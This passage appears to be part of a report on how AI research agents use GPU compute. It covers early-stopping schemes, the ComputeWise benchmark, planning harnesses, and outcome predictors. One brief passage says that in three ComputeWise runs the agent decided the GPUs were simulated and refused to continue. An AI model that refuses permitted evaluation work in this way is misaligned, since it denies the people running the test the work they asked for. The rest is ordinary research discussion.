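| 1 | 16 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | full | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 5 | 3 |

Training all sixteen runs in full would use 16 units of compute. Halving saves less wall-clock time than compute, because the last rounds cannot use many GPUs. On four GPUs, sixteen full runs take four times as long as one, while halving with checkpoints takes 1.25 times as long. On sixteen GPUs, both take as long as one full run.

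The agent also has to choose the length of the first round, and a round that is too short drops candidates almost at random. Lisha Li and colleagues devised Hyperband for this problem, and it runs several versions of successive halving with different starting lengths. With the lengths in the table, it would start 16 candidates at a sixteenth of a full run, ten at an eighth, seven at a quarter and five at a half, and train another five in full. It would try 43 candidates in total, using the compute of about 17 full runs if runs resume from checkpoints, or 23 if they start over.

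Both methods work in rounds, so one slow run can leave the other GPUs idle. ASHA, short for asynchronous successive halving, avoids this. As soon as a candidate ranks in the top half of those that have reached the same point in training, the next free GPU can train it further. If no candidate qualifies, the GPU starts a new one. The first rankings rest on only a few results, so ASHA continues training some mediocre candidates that a full round would have eliminated.

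### When early results mislead

Successive halving works only if early rankings resemble final ones. With sixteen candidates, the best one has to survive four cuts. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, independently of the others, it has only a 66% chance of surviving all four.

Halving is especially likely to discard the best candidate when learning curves cross. Some techniques, such as distorting the training images, slow a model's learning at first but improve its final performance. Suppose one candidate's loss falls from 3.6 after the first round to 3.3 after a full run, while another's falls from 3.8 to 3.2. If half of the candidates are below 3.8 after the first round, halving discards the candidate that would have finished best after a sixteenth of its training. More seeds would not help, because the early ranking is accurate for that point in training but differs from the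 final ranking.

Learning-rate schedules cause a similar problem. Most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which often makes the loss drop noticeably. A candidate that lowers its rate early can therefore look better mid-run and still finish worse, as in the hour-long tests by Chen and colleagues.

The learning-rate schedule also affects whether halving takes three units or five. If an agent gives each round its own complete schedule, the losses within a round are comparable, but the surviving models finish with low learning rates and are poor starting points for longer training. The agent then has to restart them, so halving takes five units. If it uses one long schedule, it can resume the runs and halving takes three units, but it has to compare the models before their learning rates have fallen. As a compromise, it can hold the rate constant for most of the run and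 lower it only at the end. It can then resume from the constant phase and train a short side branch with a falling rate whenever it needs a comparison.

### Nineteen hours for a four-hour decision

An agent may not act on an early result even when it is decisive. *ComputeWise*, which researchers at Salesforce and the software company Datadog published in November 2026, measures how much time this wastes. In one of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt, using four GPUs. An optimizer qualified if its training time was at most 25% longer than the baseline's and its loss at step 1,000 was at least 0.005 lower. The agent could choose from 50 training runs in the files, five for each candidate and five for the baseline, and each run took 68 to 142 minutes.

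Within half an hour, it was clear that eight of the nine candidates could not pass. A careful engineer would have stopped them then and finished only the runs that still mattered, which would have taken 4.0 hours in total. Opus trained every candidate to the end, which took 19.0 hours. It reached the correct answer and kept the GPUs busy 93% of the time. The tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520. At the same GPU price, the four-hour schedule would have cost about $110.

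The four-hour schedule relies on knowing in advance which candidate will pass. Without that knowledge, it would take about 4.4 hours. Even an agent that gave every candidate all five runs, but stopped each run at the deciding line in its log, could have finished in 6.5 hours.

### How ComputeWise works

An experiment like this uses four GPUs for most of a day, so the researchers built a simulated GPU that replays recorded runs. The agent writes and launches scripts as usual, and ordinary work such as loading data actually runs on the CPU. When a script and its settings match a recorded training job, a modified version of PyTorch makes the job wait as long as the original took, then returns the original numbers without using a GPU. The correct answer is known in advance, so agents that reach it differ only in how long they take.

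The researchers checked 194 of the jobs on real hardware. All 14 decisions that depended on training speed agreed with the recordings. On another task, the decision matched only with the PyTorch version used for the original recordings. Three runs ended when the agent concluded that the GPUs were simulated and refused to continue.

Three of the nine tasks require a complete table of results, so every job is necessary and the agent only has to schedule the jobs well. Two of these tables compare eight ways of handling a language model's key-value cache, which stores a record of earlier text while the model generates more. The other six tasks require a decision, and an early result can make later jobs unnecessary. The table shows what agents did without help.

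| Task | GPU-hours on offer | GPU-hours required | Needed | Unneeded | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache results table, jobs listed | 36.1 | 36.1 | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| Cache results table, jobs not listed | 36.1 | 36.1 | 71% | 2% | 28% |
| Larger results table, eight GPUs | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| Which cache methods are accurate enough? | 36.1 | 9.0 | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| Which of five optimizer setups to adopt? | 27.8 | 20.8 | 66% | 20% | 15% |
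| Same question, other recorded runs | 27.8 | 20.8 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Which of nine optimizers to adopt? | 70.6 | 15.4 | 22% | 69% | 9% |
| Which of three optimizers is best, with 95% confidence? | 31.6 | 15.3 | 42% | 40% | 17% |
| Which of seven data filters is best? | 10.8 | 6.2 | 70% | 0% | 30% |

Over 148 runs with eight models, the agents spent 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the other 26%. The median run took 1.44 times as long as a careful schedule. About one in four took at least twice as long, and one in fourteen more than four times as long.

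The researchers chose these tasks because agents wasted time on them, so these percentages don't estimate waste in ordinary research. They began with 28 realistic designs and dropped twelve because agents wasted too little time on them, four because agents could not reach a properly supported answer, two because a one-sentence hint removed the waste, and one because it duplicated another. A task stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of three models took 1.25 times as long as the careful schedule. The benchmark does show that current models can waste a great deal of compute on realistic requests, and how they do it.

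On the results tables, the agents lost time mainly by starting the longest job, an 8.1-hour evaluation, late. Half of them started it more than 3.4 hours in, so the other GPUs ran out of work long before it finished. On the data-filtering task, no agent trained with a filter that had already failed, but one run left all four GPUs idle for two hours between batches of training.

### Why keeping GPUs busy made things worse

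The researchers tried two simple remedies with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. One was a sentence asking the agent to keep every GPU busy until all runs had finished. The other was a job scheduler that starts the next submitted job when a GPU becomes free. Unneeded work rose from 21% of GPU time to 26% with the sentence and 25% with the scheduler.

Both remedies reduced the waste they targeted. Without help, a GPU sat idle 5.9% of the time while there was a job it could have started, and the sentence cut this to 0.5%. But most of the idle time came after the useful jobs had run out, when an agent can keep a GPU busy only by giving it unnecessary work. On the task with nine optimizers, three of six unaided runs launched fewer than the 50 available jobs. With either remedy, all twelve runs launched 49 or 50.

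The same remedies worked well on simple lists of jobs where every result was required. Sonnet took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule to finish fourteen short jobs, and the sentence reminding it to use its hardware reduced this to 1.02 times. Such a reminder can help an agent that already knows which runs it needs, but it does not help the agent decide which runs to stop.

### A plan made before the first run

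The researchers then built a harness, software that surrounds an agent and structures its work. Before any job starts, the agent writes a plan that quotes the decision rule and lists every job the rule might require, with a guess at how long each will take. For each candidate, the agent picks the result that could eliminate it using the least compute and marks that result as a check. The candidate's other jobs start only after it passes the check. If a value in the log could decide the question during a run, the agent specifies which line to watch. If a few completed runs might be enough to decide it, the agent specifies when to test them.

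An ordinary program then starts and stops the jobs, and calls an agent only when a result needs judgement. The program uses the progress in the logs to correct the estimated job lengths, and tries to start the longest chain of work first. It puts a candidate's score next to the score it has to match, and leaves an agent to apply the decision rule.

On one task, a method for compressing the cache qualified only if it scored within two points of the uncompressed model on every test. Sonnet used two short tests to check each method. After 30 minutes, one method had scored 59.96 against the uncompressed model's 62.42, and an agent rejected it seven seconds later. The program then stopped one of the method's tests and cancelled two others, including an 8.1-hour evaluation. Five more methods failed within the same half hour. Sonnet answered after 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours in an unaided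 run.

Across three Claude models, the harness improved 25 of 26 combinations of model and task and cut the time spent beyond the careful schedule by about 90%. With GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol included, the reduction was 82%. A typical run with a Claude model used less than $15 of tokens and, in the combinations that improved, saved between 1.2 and 57 GPU-hours. Astra's runs used $18 to $183 of tokens, so on short tasks the planning could cost more than the GPU time it saves.

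The harness failed when the plan was wrong. On the task that required 95% confidence, a careful schedule of three preplanned tests gives an answer at the second test, after 24 of the 49 runs. Only 27 of 48 plans included any early tests, and Haiku's never did. Seventeen of the agents that planned no early tests completed all 49 runs and took about twice as long as necessary. Some of them had chosen to test only once, at the end, which is statistically sound but slow.

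The agents were also poor at guessing which job would be longest. In every plan for the eight-GPU table, they underestimated the 8.1-hour evaluation relative to the other jobs, by a factor of 1.4 to 12, and the program started it late in 45 of 47 runs. The underestimates were only part of the cause, because when the researchers put the true length into the plans, the program would still have started the evaluation immediately in only 21 of the 47 runs.

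The researchers tuned the harness on all nine tasks, so its savings may be smaller on new ones. They also tested it only on single-GPU jobs that the agent could list in advance. When each result suggests the next experiment, an agent can plan when to stop the current run but cannot list the later runs.

### Quitting too soon

Agents also stop runs that they have time to finish. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu et al., 2025) gave agents 20 tasks from language-model research, such as designing a reward for reinforcement learning, with up to 36 hours for each. In one case, an agent with about 21 hours left was watching a training run that would take about ten hours, so it had time to finish the run and do another of the same length. It decided that progress was too slow, killed the run and looked for a simpler method that might train faster.

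Under the rule at the start of this section, slow progress justifies stopping only if it lowers q or if a new method offers a better chance for each remaining hour. The agent had no sign that the run would fail, since a run that is slow but on schedule gives no new information about its result.

Other agents could not wait. GPT-5 fell into a rapid loop of actions as soon as training began, which ended its attempts early. It scored almost nothing on the loss-design and reward-design tasks, on a scale where the reference solution scores about 80. On tasks closer to ordinary software engineering, it scored 60, more than any other model tested. Claude Sonnet 4 paused correctly while training ran and scored 13 on the loss tasks and 12 on the reward tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that reliable tool use made the main difference on those two kinds of task.

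Agents can also lose track of their own jobs during long runs. One agent started an inference job on a GPU and forgot about it. Fifty-five steps later, it launched a training run that needed every GPU on the machine, and the run failed because it ran out of memory.

Agents took more than eleven hours on average to reach their best scores on InnovatorBench, compared with about 1.75 hours on PaperBench. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to InnovatorBench's long training phases. An agent that judges progress by the pace of a coding task may give up long before a good method has time to work.

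The models in this test date from 2025, and newer agents seem to be better at waiting. Prime Intellect's agents worked productively for days, and the Hugging Face agent was inactive while its jobs ran. Having a simple program wait for the jobs avoids the problem of impatience, because the agent does not run in the meantime.

### Branching from a checkpoint

Besides finishing a run or discarding it, an agent can return to a checkpoint and continue with different settings. Testing four changes made halfway through a run would take the compute of four full runs if each started from scratch. Training the first half once and branching four times from there takes the compute of 2.5 full runs.

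*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system built around this idea. The system improves language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It arranges training phases in a tree and uses a formula similar to ArchPilot's to choose which branch to extend. An agent then studies the branch's learning curves and other measurements, picks a checkpoint and proposes new settings. The agent can also start again from the original model, and the system forces it to if too few branches have started that way.

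A new branch keeps only the model's weights. It resets the data order and the optimizer's running record of past steps. The agent can therefore change almost any setting, including the type of optimizer, without interference from the old settings. To save storage, the system trains and saves only a small set of additional weights, whose size must stay the same along a branch.

In Fang and colleagues' system, a second agent compares the current run's curves with those of the best completed strategy every 15 minutes and decides whether to continue the run. It stopped 62.1% of runs across four tasks, and they estimate that this reduced GPU use by 40% to 60%. Within 16 rounds, the system beat a grid search, which tries fixed combinations of settings, by a relative 6% to 15%. It used 4,159 to 10,013 GPU-hours per task, compared with 4,543 to 16,846 for the conventional searches.

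One result suggests that some of the stopped runs might have gone on to win, though the share of runs stopped does not show how many. The best strategy for a set of chemistry problems had five phases, with validation scores of 29.2%, 31.0%, 33.2%, 32.8% and 35.6%. The fourth phase allowed the model to write longer answers and slightly lowered its score. An agent that abandoned a branch whenever its score fell would have stopped just before the best result.

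Branching also shows only how changing the settings at that point affects a partly trained model. To find out whether the new settings work from the start of training, the agent still has to do a full run.

### Agents as monitors of training runs

Deciding when to stop a run requires monitoring it, and companies increasingly leave the monitoring to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reported in TechRadar that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks, a figure from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

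EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents succeeded, without human intervention, at monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate covers 1 August to 18 October 2026. The corresponding estimate for writing the code that runs finished models was 25%.

The 79% is a success rate for tasks, not the share of faults that agents detect, so it would be a mistake to use it as the share of failures noticed in the retry formulas. If most of the runs were healthy, an agent could succeed at many of these tasks by correctly reporting no fault. The figure also does not separate missed faults from false alarms. A missed fault can waste the rest of a run, while a false alarm may waste a few minutes of a researcher's time or, if the agent is allowed to stop jobs, a good run.

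Reported success rates also depend on how success is judged. For the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which could easily include training runs with silent faults. OpenAI updated its method for at least some of the November results, so the same exclusions may not apply to the 79%. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so changes in success rates over time do not necessarily reflect better agents.

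How often a monitor should check depends on the length of the run. With a check every 15 minutes, a visible fault goes unnoticed for about seven and a half minutes on average. That is 0.3% of a 38-hour run and adds almost nothing to the detection delay, but it is a quarter of a 30-minute run. A check that measures the wrong thing will miss stalled runs, as the Hugging Face monitor did. With little compute, a program can check whether the step count is rising and whether the run is on track to finish in the remaining time, and alert an agent if either check fails.

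To measure how well agents detect less obvious faults, researchers would need to test them on a mix of healthy runs and runs with known faults. A simulated GPU like the one in ComputeWise could make such a test practical, since researchers could record each faulty run once and replay it to any number of agents.

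## Can an agent predict a result instead of running the experiment?

An agent that stops a bad run early has still used compute on the start of it. If it could tell from the code and a description that an idea would fail, it could skip the run entirely. A language model can write sixteen variations of a training script in minutes, but testing them all could take weeks, so several research groups now run only the candidates that a model ranks highest. The ranking filters candidates as a pilot run does, but without any training.

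*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026), an Amazon study, estimates that Claude Opus 5 can score 16 candidates for about $6.30. A typical experiment in the study's collection used 42 GPU-hours, or about $127, so ranking 16 candidates costs about 5% as much as running one experiment. The savings depend on how often the ranking is right.

### What predictors read and what they return

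Some predictors choose which of two programs will do better. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model two complete programs for the same task and asked which would score higher. With only the code and a description of the task, the model chose correctly 56.7% of the time. Adding a short report on the data, which might include a warning that only 8.5% of the examples are positive, raised this to 61.3%. A report on unrelated data made almost no difference.

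In the Meta paper *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) also give the model the programs that the agent has already run in the same search, with their scores. They ask the model for a preference rather than a score because language models were unreliable at forecasting scores in the team's early trials.

Other predictors return a number. Wang and colleagues give the predictor a starting recipe and a proposed change, then ask it for the expected gain in the final score. They can also include records of hundreds of past experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives its models only the task, the current program with its score, and the proposed change. An agent can use a number, but not a preference between candidates, to judge whether even the best candidate would probably gain too little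 to justify a run.

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict what a program would print, including error messages, the training log and the final score. An agent can use this text to fix a predicted crash without running the program.

### How often the predictions are right

Researchers test a predictor by comparing its predictions with the known results of real runs. The table lists the main results alongside a baseline, which is either chance or a simple rule.

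| Study | Prediction | Baseline | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | better of two programs | 50% by chance, 50.8% by picking the more complex one | 58.8–61.5% |
| Foster and colleagues, reading only | more promising of two programs | 50% by chance | 64.7–69.4% |
| Foster and colleagues, with pilot runs | more promising of two programs | 50% by chance | 78.5–84.0% |
| Bansal and colleagues | whether a change helps or hurts | 50% by coin toss | 69–82% |
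| Wang and colleagues, records from the same setting | ranking by gain (correlation) | 0 by chance, 0.60 by linear regression | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues, records from other settings | ranking by gain (correlation) | 0 by chance, 0.36 by copying similar experiments | 0.73 |

Even running both programs doesn't always show which is better. Across the 18,438 pairs that Zheng and colleagues collected from 26 tasks, the program with the higher validation score also did better on the hidden test data only 72.2% of the time. The model's predictions from the code and the data report therefore improved on guessing by about half as much as hours of training did. Longer lists were harder, and when the model ranked five programs, its first choice was the best one 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

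The measured accuracy depends on which pairs the researchers include. Foster and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores, because noise could decide the winner. On a similar set that kept those pairs, GPT-5 was right only about 59% of the time. An agent has to rank whatever candidates it has, including many that are nearly equal.

Bansal and colleagues had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight MLE-bench tasks, half intended to raise the score and half to lower it, and ran each change once. Of the five models that predicted the results, Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction right for 82% of changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the results. R² ranged from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. All five models underestimated large effects.

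These results may be better than an agent would get in practice. An agent usually ranks ideas that are all meant to help, and these are probably harder to tell apart than a mix of good and deliberately bad ones. Each run also had a 15-minute limit, and an agent has little need for a predictor when runs are that short.

*TasteVal* includes a test in which models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and scores of earlier ones. Always predicting the best score so far gave an average error of 0.561, measured relative to the usual change between experiments, and always predicting the last score gave 0.608. Because of noise in training and scoring, even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models' error was about halfway between 0.608 and that limit.

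Predictors can also compare research ideas before anyone has written code. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and gave it a tool for finding papers. The system picked the better of two natural language processing ideas 64.4% of the time, far more often than human experts did, and was almost as accurate on unpublished ideas.

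### How accuracy turns into saved runs

Suppose an agent has 16 candidates and a full run takes 300 GPU-hours. Assume that the candidates' true gains follow a normal distribution and that the predictor's scores have a correlation of ρ with them. Bansal and colleagues point out that the top-ranked candidate then has, on average, a share ρ (the square root of R²) of the best candidate's gain, with both gains measured from the average candidate. Under the same assumptions, the predictor picks the better of two random candidates with probability

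1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A predictor that is right 75% of the time therefore has ρ = 0.71. The best of 16 candidates is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean, so the predictor's first choice is on average 0.71 × 1.77 = 1.25 standard deviations better. Without a predictor, the agent would need nearly six full runs to do as well, because the best of five random candidates averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of six averages 1.27. The predictor saves almost five runs, or about 1,400 GPU-hours.

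| Accuracy on pairs | ρ | Gain of the top-ranked candidate (standard deviations) | Random runs needed to match it | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 61.5% | 0.35 | 0.62 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 67% | 0.51 | 0.90 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 | 16 | 15 |

When runs are this large, even a weak predictor with 61.5% accuracy saves about 360 GPU-hours per choice, far more than the ranking uses. If each run took five minutes on one GPU, the same predictor would save six minutes of GPU time per choice, and the agent might as well run more candidates.

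Ranking more candidates improves the result only slowly. The best of 32 candidates is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, and a predictor with 75% accuracy gains only 0.21 standard deviations from ranking 32 candidates instead of 16.

### Predictors inside a search

Foster and colleagues added their predictor to AIRA-dojo, an agent that repeatedly modifies its best program so far. Normally, the agent writes one new version and runs it. With the predictor, it writes 15 versions, compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament and runs only the winner.

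The researchers tested this on 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a set of machine learning problems taken from recent papers. The agent had 24 hours on one H200 GPU for each task, and they repeated every test ten times. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst result any agent achieved and 1 is the best published result. The average score was 0.684 without a predictor, 0.711 with one that only read the candidates, and 0.729 with one that also spent about five minutes on pilot runs before choosing.

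To measure how much better selection could help, the researchers also ran every candidate at each step and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra time. This reached 0.748, so the reading-only predictor achieved about 40% of the possible gain and the predictor with pilots about 70%. But the evidence that the predictors help is fairly weak. On a random task, a randomly chosen run with either predictor beat a run without one about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals start barely above 50%.

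The reading-only agent matched the unguided agent's 24-hour score in 14.9 hours and the agent with pilots matched it in 15.5, a speedup of about 1.6 times in both cases. The worked example suggests a speedup of nearly three times for a predictor that is right 65% of the time. The smaller speedup is unsurprising, because the predictor in the full search used a smaller language model than those in the accuracy tests, and the best version at one step does not always lead to the best final program.

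Zheng and colleagues report a larger speedup. Their agent, ForeAgent, proposes ten improvements at a time, uses the predictor to discard those it is confident are worse, and runs one of the rest. On five scientific tasks from MLE-bench, it reached its best performance in a sixth of the time needed by AIDE, an existing agent. After 12 hours, it had beaten 73.9% of human contestants on average, compared with 69.5% for AIDE.

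Most of that gain came from one task, finding cacti in aerial photographs, where the share of contestants beaten rose from 69.8% to 87.7%. The share rose from 47.5% to 53.1% on telling icebergs from ships and fell slightly on predicting ventilator pressure. On the other two tasks, both agents beat at least 99% of contestants. The sixfold figure is at best a rough estimate, because each task was run only three times and results differed widely between runs.

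The share of attempted improvements that raised the score on the hidden test data is a more direct measure. It was 30% for AIDE and 53% for ForeAgent. By the 1/p rule for retries, AIDE needed about 3.3 runs for each such improvement and ForeAgent about 1.9.

### Learning from earlier experiments

A predictor may do better if it can read the results of similar experiments. Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and speeding up finished models. The experiments used about 172,000 H100-hours in total.

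In five of the settings, Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of new changes, both with and without records from the same setting. The average correlation between its ranking of the changes and the real one was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with them. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level increased it to 0.89. In the same setting, the weakest of 13 language models with records did slightly better than the strongest without them.

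The researchers then tested whether this knowledge transfers to a new setting. They chose five small language models with different designs and training recipes, and predicted results for each using records from the other four. With these records, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Simple statistical methods did worse with the records than Opus did without them. In one example, the Muon optimizer had improved most of the other recipes, so a method that copies the results of similar experiments predicted that a Muon variant would improve the loss by 0.018 bits per byte. But the recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the loss 0.036 worse. Without records, Opus predicted that the variant would make it 0.035 worse.

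Better rankings also led to better choices. When each method selected three of 16 candidates, the best of the three fell short of the best available by an average of 0.0111 bits per byte with random selection, 0.0025 with Opus alone and 0.0012 with Opus and records from other settings. On Marin, one of the five models, the records made the choices very slightly worse. The difference between 0.0025 and 0.0012 is also smaller than the seed noise in these settings, which was 0.003 to 0.006, so some of the "best" candidates may have ranked best by chance.

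In a longer test, the predictor chose 24 experiments over eight rounds and received the results of its earlier choices. Compared with starting with no records, the best result it found was 15.8% better when it started with 244 records from the same setting and 11.6% better when it started with 244 from other settings. The researchers replayed recorded experiments, so the list of candidates did not change in response to what the predictor learned.

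At that setting's average of about 18 GPU-hours per experiment, producing the 244 records would have taken roughly 4,400 GPU-hours, ten times as much as the 24 experiments they helped to choose. Using them makes sense if a laboratory already has them or can reuse them for many projects, which is a good reason to keep the results of failed experiments too.

### Unusual ideas and shared mistakes

A predictor relies on past results and common practice, so it may be least reliable for ideas that depart from them. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, a model proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger in a program that identifies dog breeds. Opus 5.5 predicted that this change would worsen the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but it improved the score by one standard deviation. An agent that ran only its top-ranked candidates would not have discovered the mistake, because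 it would not have run this experiment.

Current tests provide little evidence about truly original ideas, because agents rarely propose any. *TasteVal* used an AI model to classify 540 of the agents' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from their best runs. None of these, nor any of the human experts' submissions, contained a component new to the research literature.

One remedy, used by Ko and colleagues, is to add a bonus to each candidate's predicted gain that is larger when the predictor is less confident. In a test that changed only the bonus, the agent beat an average of 45.4% of human contestants with it and 38.6% without it. The bonus helps ideas with uncertain predictions, but an unusual idea gets almost no bonus if the predictor confidently predicts a low gain for it.

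A predictor's mistakes can affect every candidate it ranks, whereas noise affects each training run separately. If the predictor overrates an optimizer, all candidates that use it will rank too high, and adding more candidates does not correct the error. The predictor in Zheng and colleagues' study was right 76.4% of the time on matching patent phrases but 38.7% of the time on predicting forest types from map data, which is worse than guessing. On a task like the forest one, the ranking would steer the agent towards weaker programs at every step.

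Combining several models' predictions improves accuracy only slightly. Foster and colleagues took a majority vote among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were individually right 65% to 67% of the time. The vote was right 68% of the time. It would have been right about 74% of the time if the models' mistakes were independent, so the models evidently tend to misjudge the same pairs.

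### The winner still has to run

An agent can use a prediction to choose an experiment, but it cannot report the prediction as a result. Ko and colleagues found that an agent can skip some runs when the predictor is confident, using the predicted output to decide what to change next. This reduced the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%, with broadly similar final scores. The agent still runs any candidate predicted to set a new best score, because its final submission must have a real score.

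That predictor learned from about 500,000 recorded runs. Its predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs on tasks it had seen in training, but only 53.3% on new tasks. It was least accurate at predicting which programs would exceed their time limit, and each one it misses takes a full run's time.

A predictor raises the chance that each full run succeeds but does not shorten the run. If an agent has three full runs and a predictor doubles the share of tested ideas that are good from 20% to 40%, the chance of at least one success rises from 49% to 78%. The agent still has only three attempts, and a hardware fault or damaged data file can ruin any of them, however good the idea is. Script bugs need a separate check before launch, such as Amazon's Code Fixer.

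## Do more GPUs or more hours buy more useful attempts?

An agent that can make only a few more full runs may be short of GPU-hours, time, or both. More GPUs save time only if the agent can use them in parallel, and more time does not help an agent that has used up its GPU-hours.

### Four runs at once or one after another

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p = 0.5, independently of the others. By the basic retry formula, at least one of four runs succeeds 94% of the time, whether the agent does them in parallel or in sequence. Working in sequence uses less compute on average because the agent stops at the first success. It always needs the first run, needs a second half the time, a third a quarter of the time and a fourth an eighth of the time, so it makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 runs on average, compared with four in parallel.

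| Arrangement | Chance of success | Average compute | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at once | 94% | 4 runs | 1 run | 1 run |
| Two at a time | 94% | 2.5 runs | 1.25 runs | 2 runs |
| One after another | 94% | 1.9 runs | 1.9 runs | 4 runs |

In the earlier example, each run uses 300 GPU-hours. Running four at once on 32 GPUs uses 1,200 GPU-hours and takes 37.5 hours. Running up to four in sequence on eight GPUs, stopping at the first success, uses about 560 GPU-hours and takes 70 hours on average, but can take up to 150 hours. An agent with 600 GPU-hours can't complete four runs at once, however many GPUs are free. If an agent has plenty of GPU-hours but only enough time for one run, launching four together raises its chance of at least one success from 50% to 94%.

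With 32 free GPUs, the agent could also use all of them for one run at a time. On average, this finishes sooner than four simultaneous runs if quadrupling the GPUs makes each run more than 1.9 times as fast. Runs with large models often speed up that much, but runs with small ones may not, because the GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data.

### Shared bugs and dependent experiments

Simultaneous copies of a script also share its bugs. Suppose that 30% of scripts contain a bug that ruins every run, and that runs of the other scripts succeed 71% of the time. A single run succeeds about half the time, but the chance that at least one of four simultaneous copies succeeds is only 70%, compared with 94% if their failures were independent. An agent that runs one attempt at a time, and finds and fixes the bug after its first failure, succeeds within four runs 99% of the time. Simultaneous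 copies protect better against hardware faults and unlucky seeds, which affect each run separately.

The agent can launch experiments on different ideas instead of copies of the same experiment, but agents tend to have the same ideas. *ResearchGym* examined more than 20 runs on a task in which a model has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones. All of them combined small trainable add-ons to the network with a penalty for changing important weights, although the agents gave their methods different names. The four agents in *Athanor* all built their first training mixtures around the same public dataset within an hour. It supplied 76% to 87% of the public examples in each mixture.

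When each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra GPUs cannot run them at the same time. A run at Hugging Face took 38 hours on eight GPUs. Ten such runs in sequence would take almost 16 days, whether the agent had one eight-GPU machine or a hundred. With a hundred machines, the agent could test a hundred ideas in 38 hours, but it would have to choose them all before seeing any results.

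In the *Athanor* campaign, a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes, so about 50 rounds of training and evaluation would fit one after another into its 104 hours. To produce the final model, the agents fine-tuned a model, improved it with reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of several versions, and then trained the result on its own best answers. More GPUs would have let them try more variants at each stage, but each stage needed a model from the one before.

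The agents in that campaign could still read each other's notes and results between stages, and they copied models from teammates 57 times. Models trained by a single agent reached an average score of 61.7, while combinations of several agents' models reached 65.5. After hour 21, every new best model combined the work of several agents.

A long campaign may use few GPUs at a time. The search for network designs in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks, an average of 1.4 GPUs. Eight GPUs could have supplied that compute in under two weeks, but only if the agent had always had enough work ready to run on all eight.

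### Eight GPUs and a shared pool of programs

AIRA2, the Meta system, keeps several GPUs busy while letting later attempts build on earlier ones. Each worker is an agent with its own GPU, and a central program stores every candidate solution with its score. When a worker is free, the central program gives it an earlier solution to modify or, 15% of the time, two to combine. The worker then writes, runs and debugs code before submitting a new solution. No worker waits for the others, so one nine-hour job does not hold up seven short ones.

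The central program usually picks good solutions but sometimes picks weaker ones. With N candidates, it picks the one ranked r with probability proportional to

(N − r + 1)^(1/T),

where a lower T favours the leaders more strongly. At the system's setting of T = 0.2, the best of ten candidates is chosen 45% of the time and the second best 27%.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions, then removed one part at a time. The table gives the average percentage of human entries it beat, with standard errors of about three to four points.

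| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8 GPUs, no learning from earlier solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| 8 GPUs, no interactive debugging | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

At 24 hours, using four GPUs instead of one added 14 points, while going from four to eight added less than one point. Eight GPUs also scored higher than one for the same total compute. The lead was within the noise at 24 GPU-hours (three hours on eight GPUs or 24 hours on one), but it grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. The researchers attribute this to several workers being able to modify the same solution in different ways, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on one approach.

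The extra GPUs helped much less when every attempt started from scratch. The score rose quickly for a few hours, then levelled off at about what a single GPU eventually reached with the normal search.

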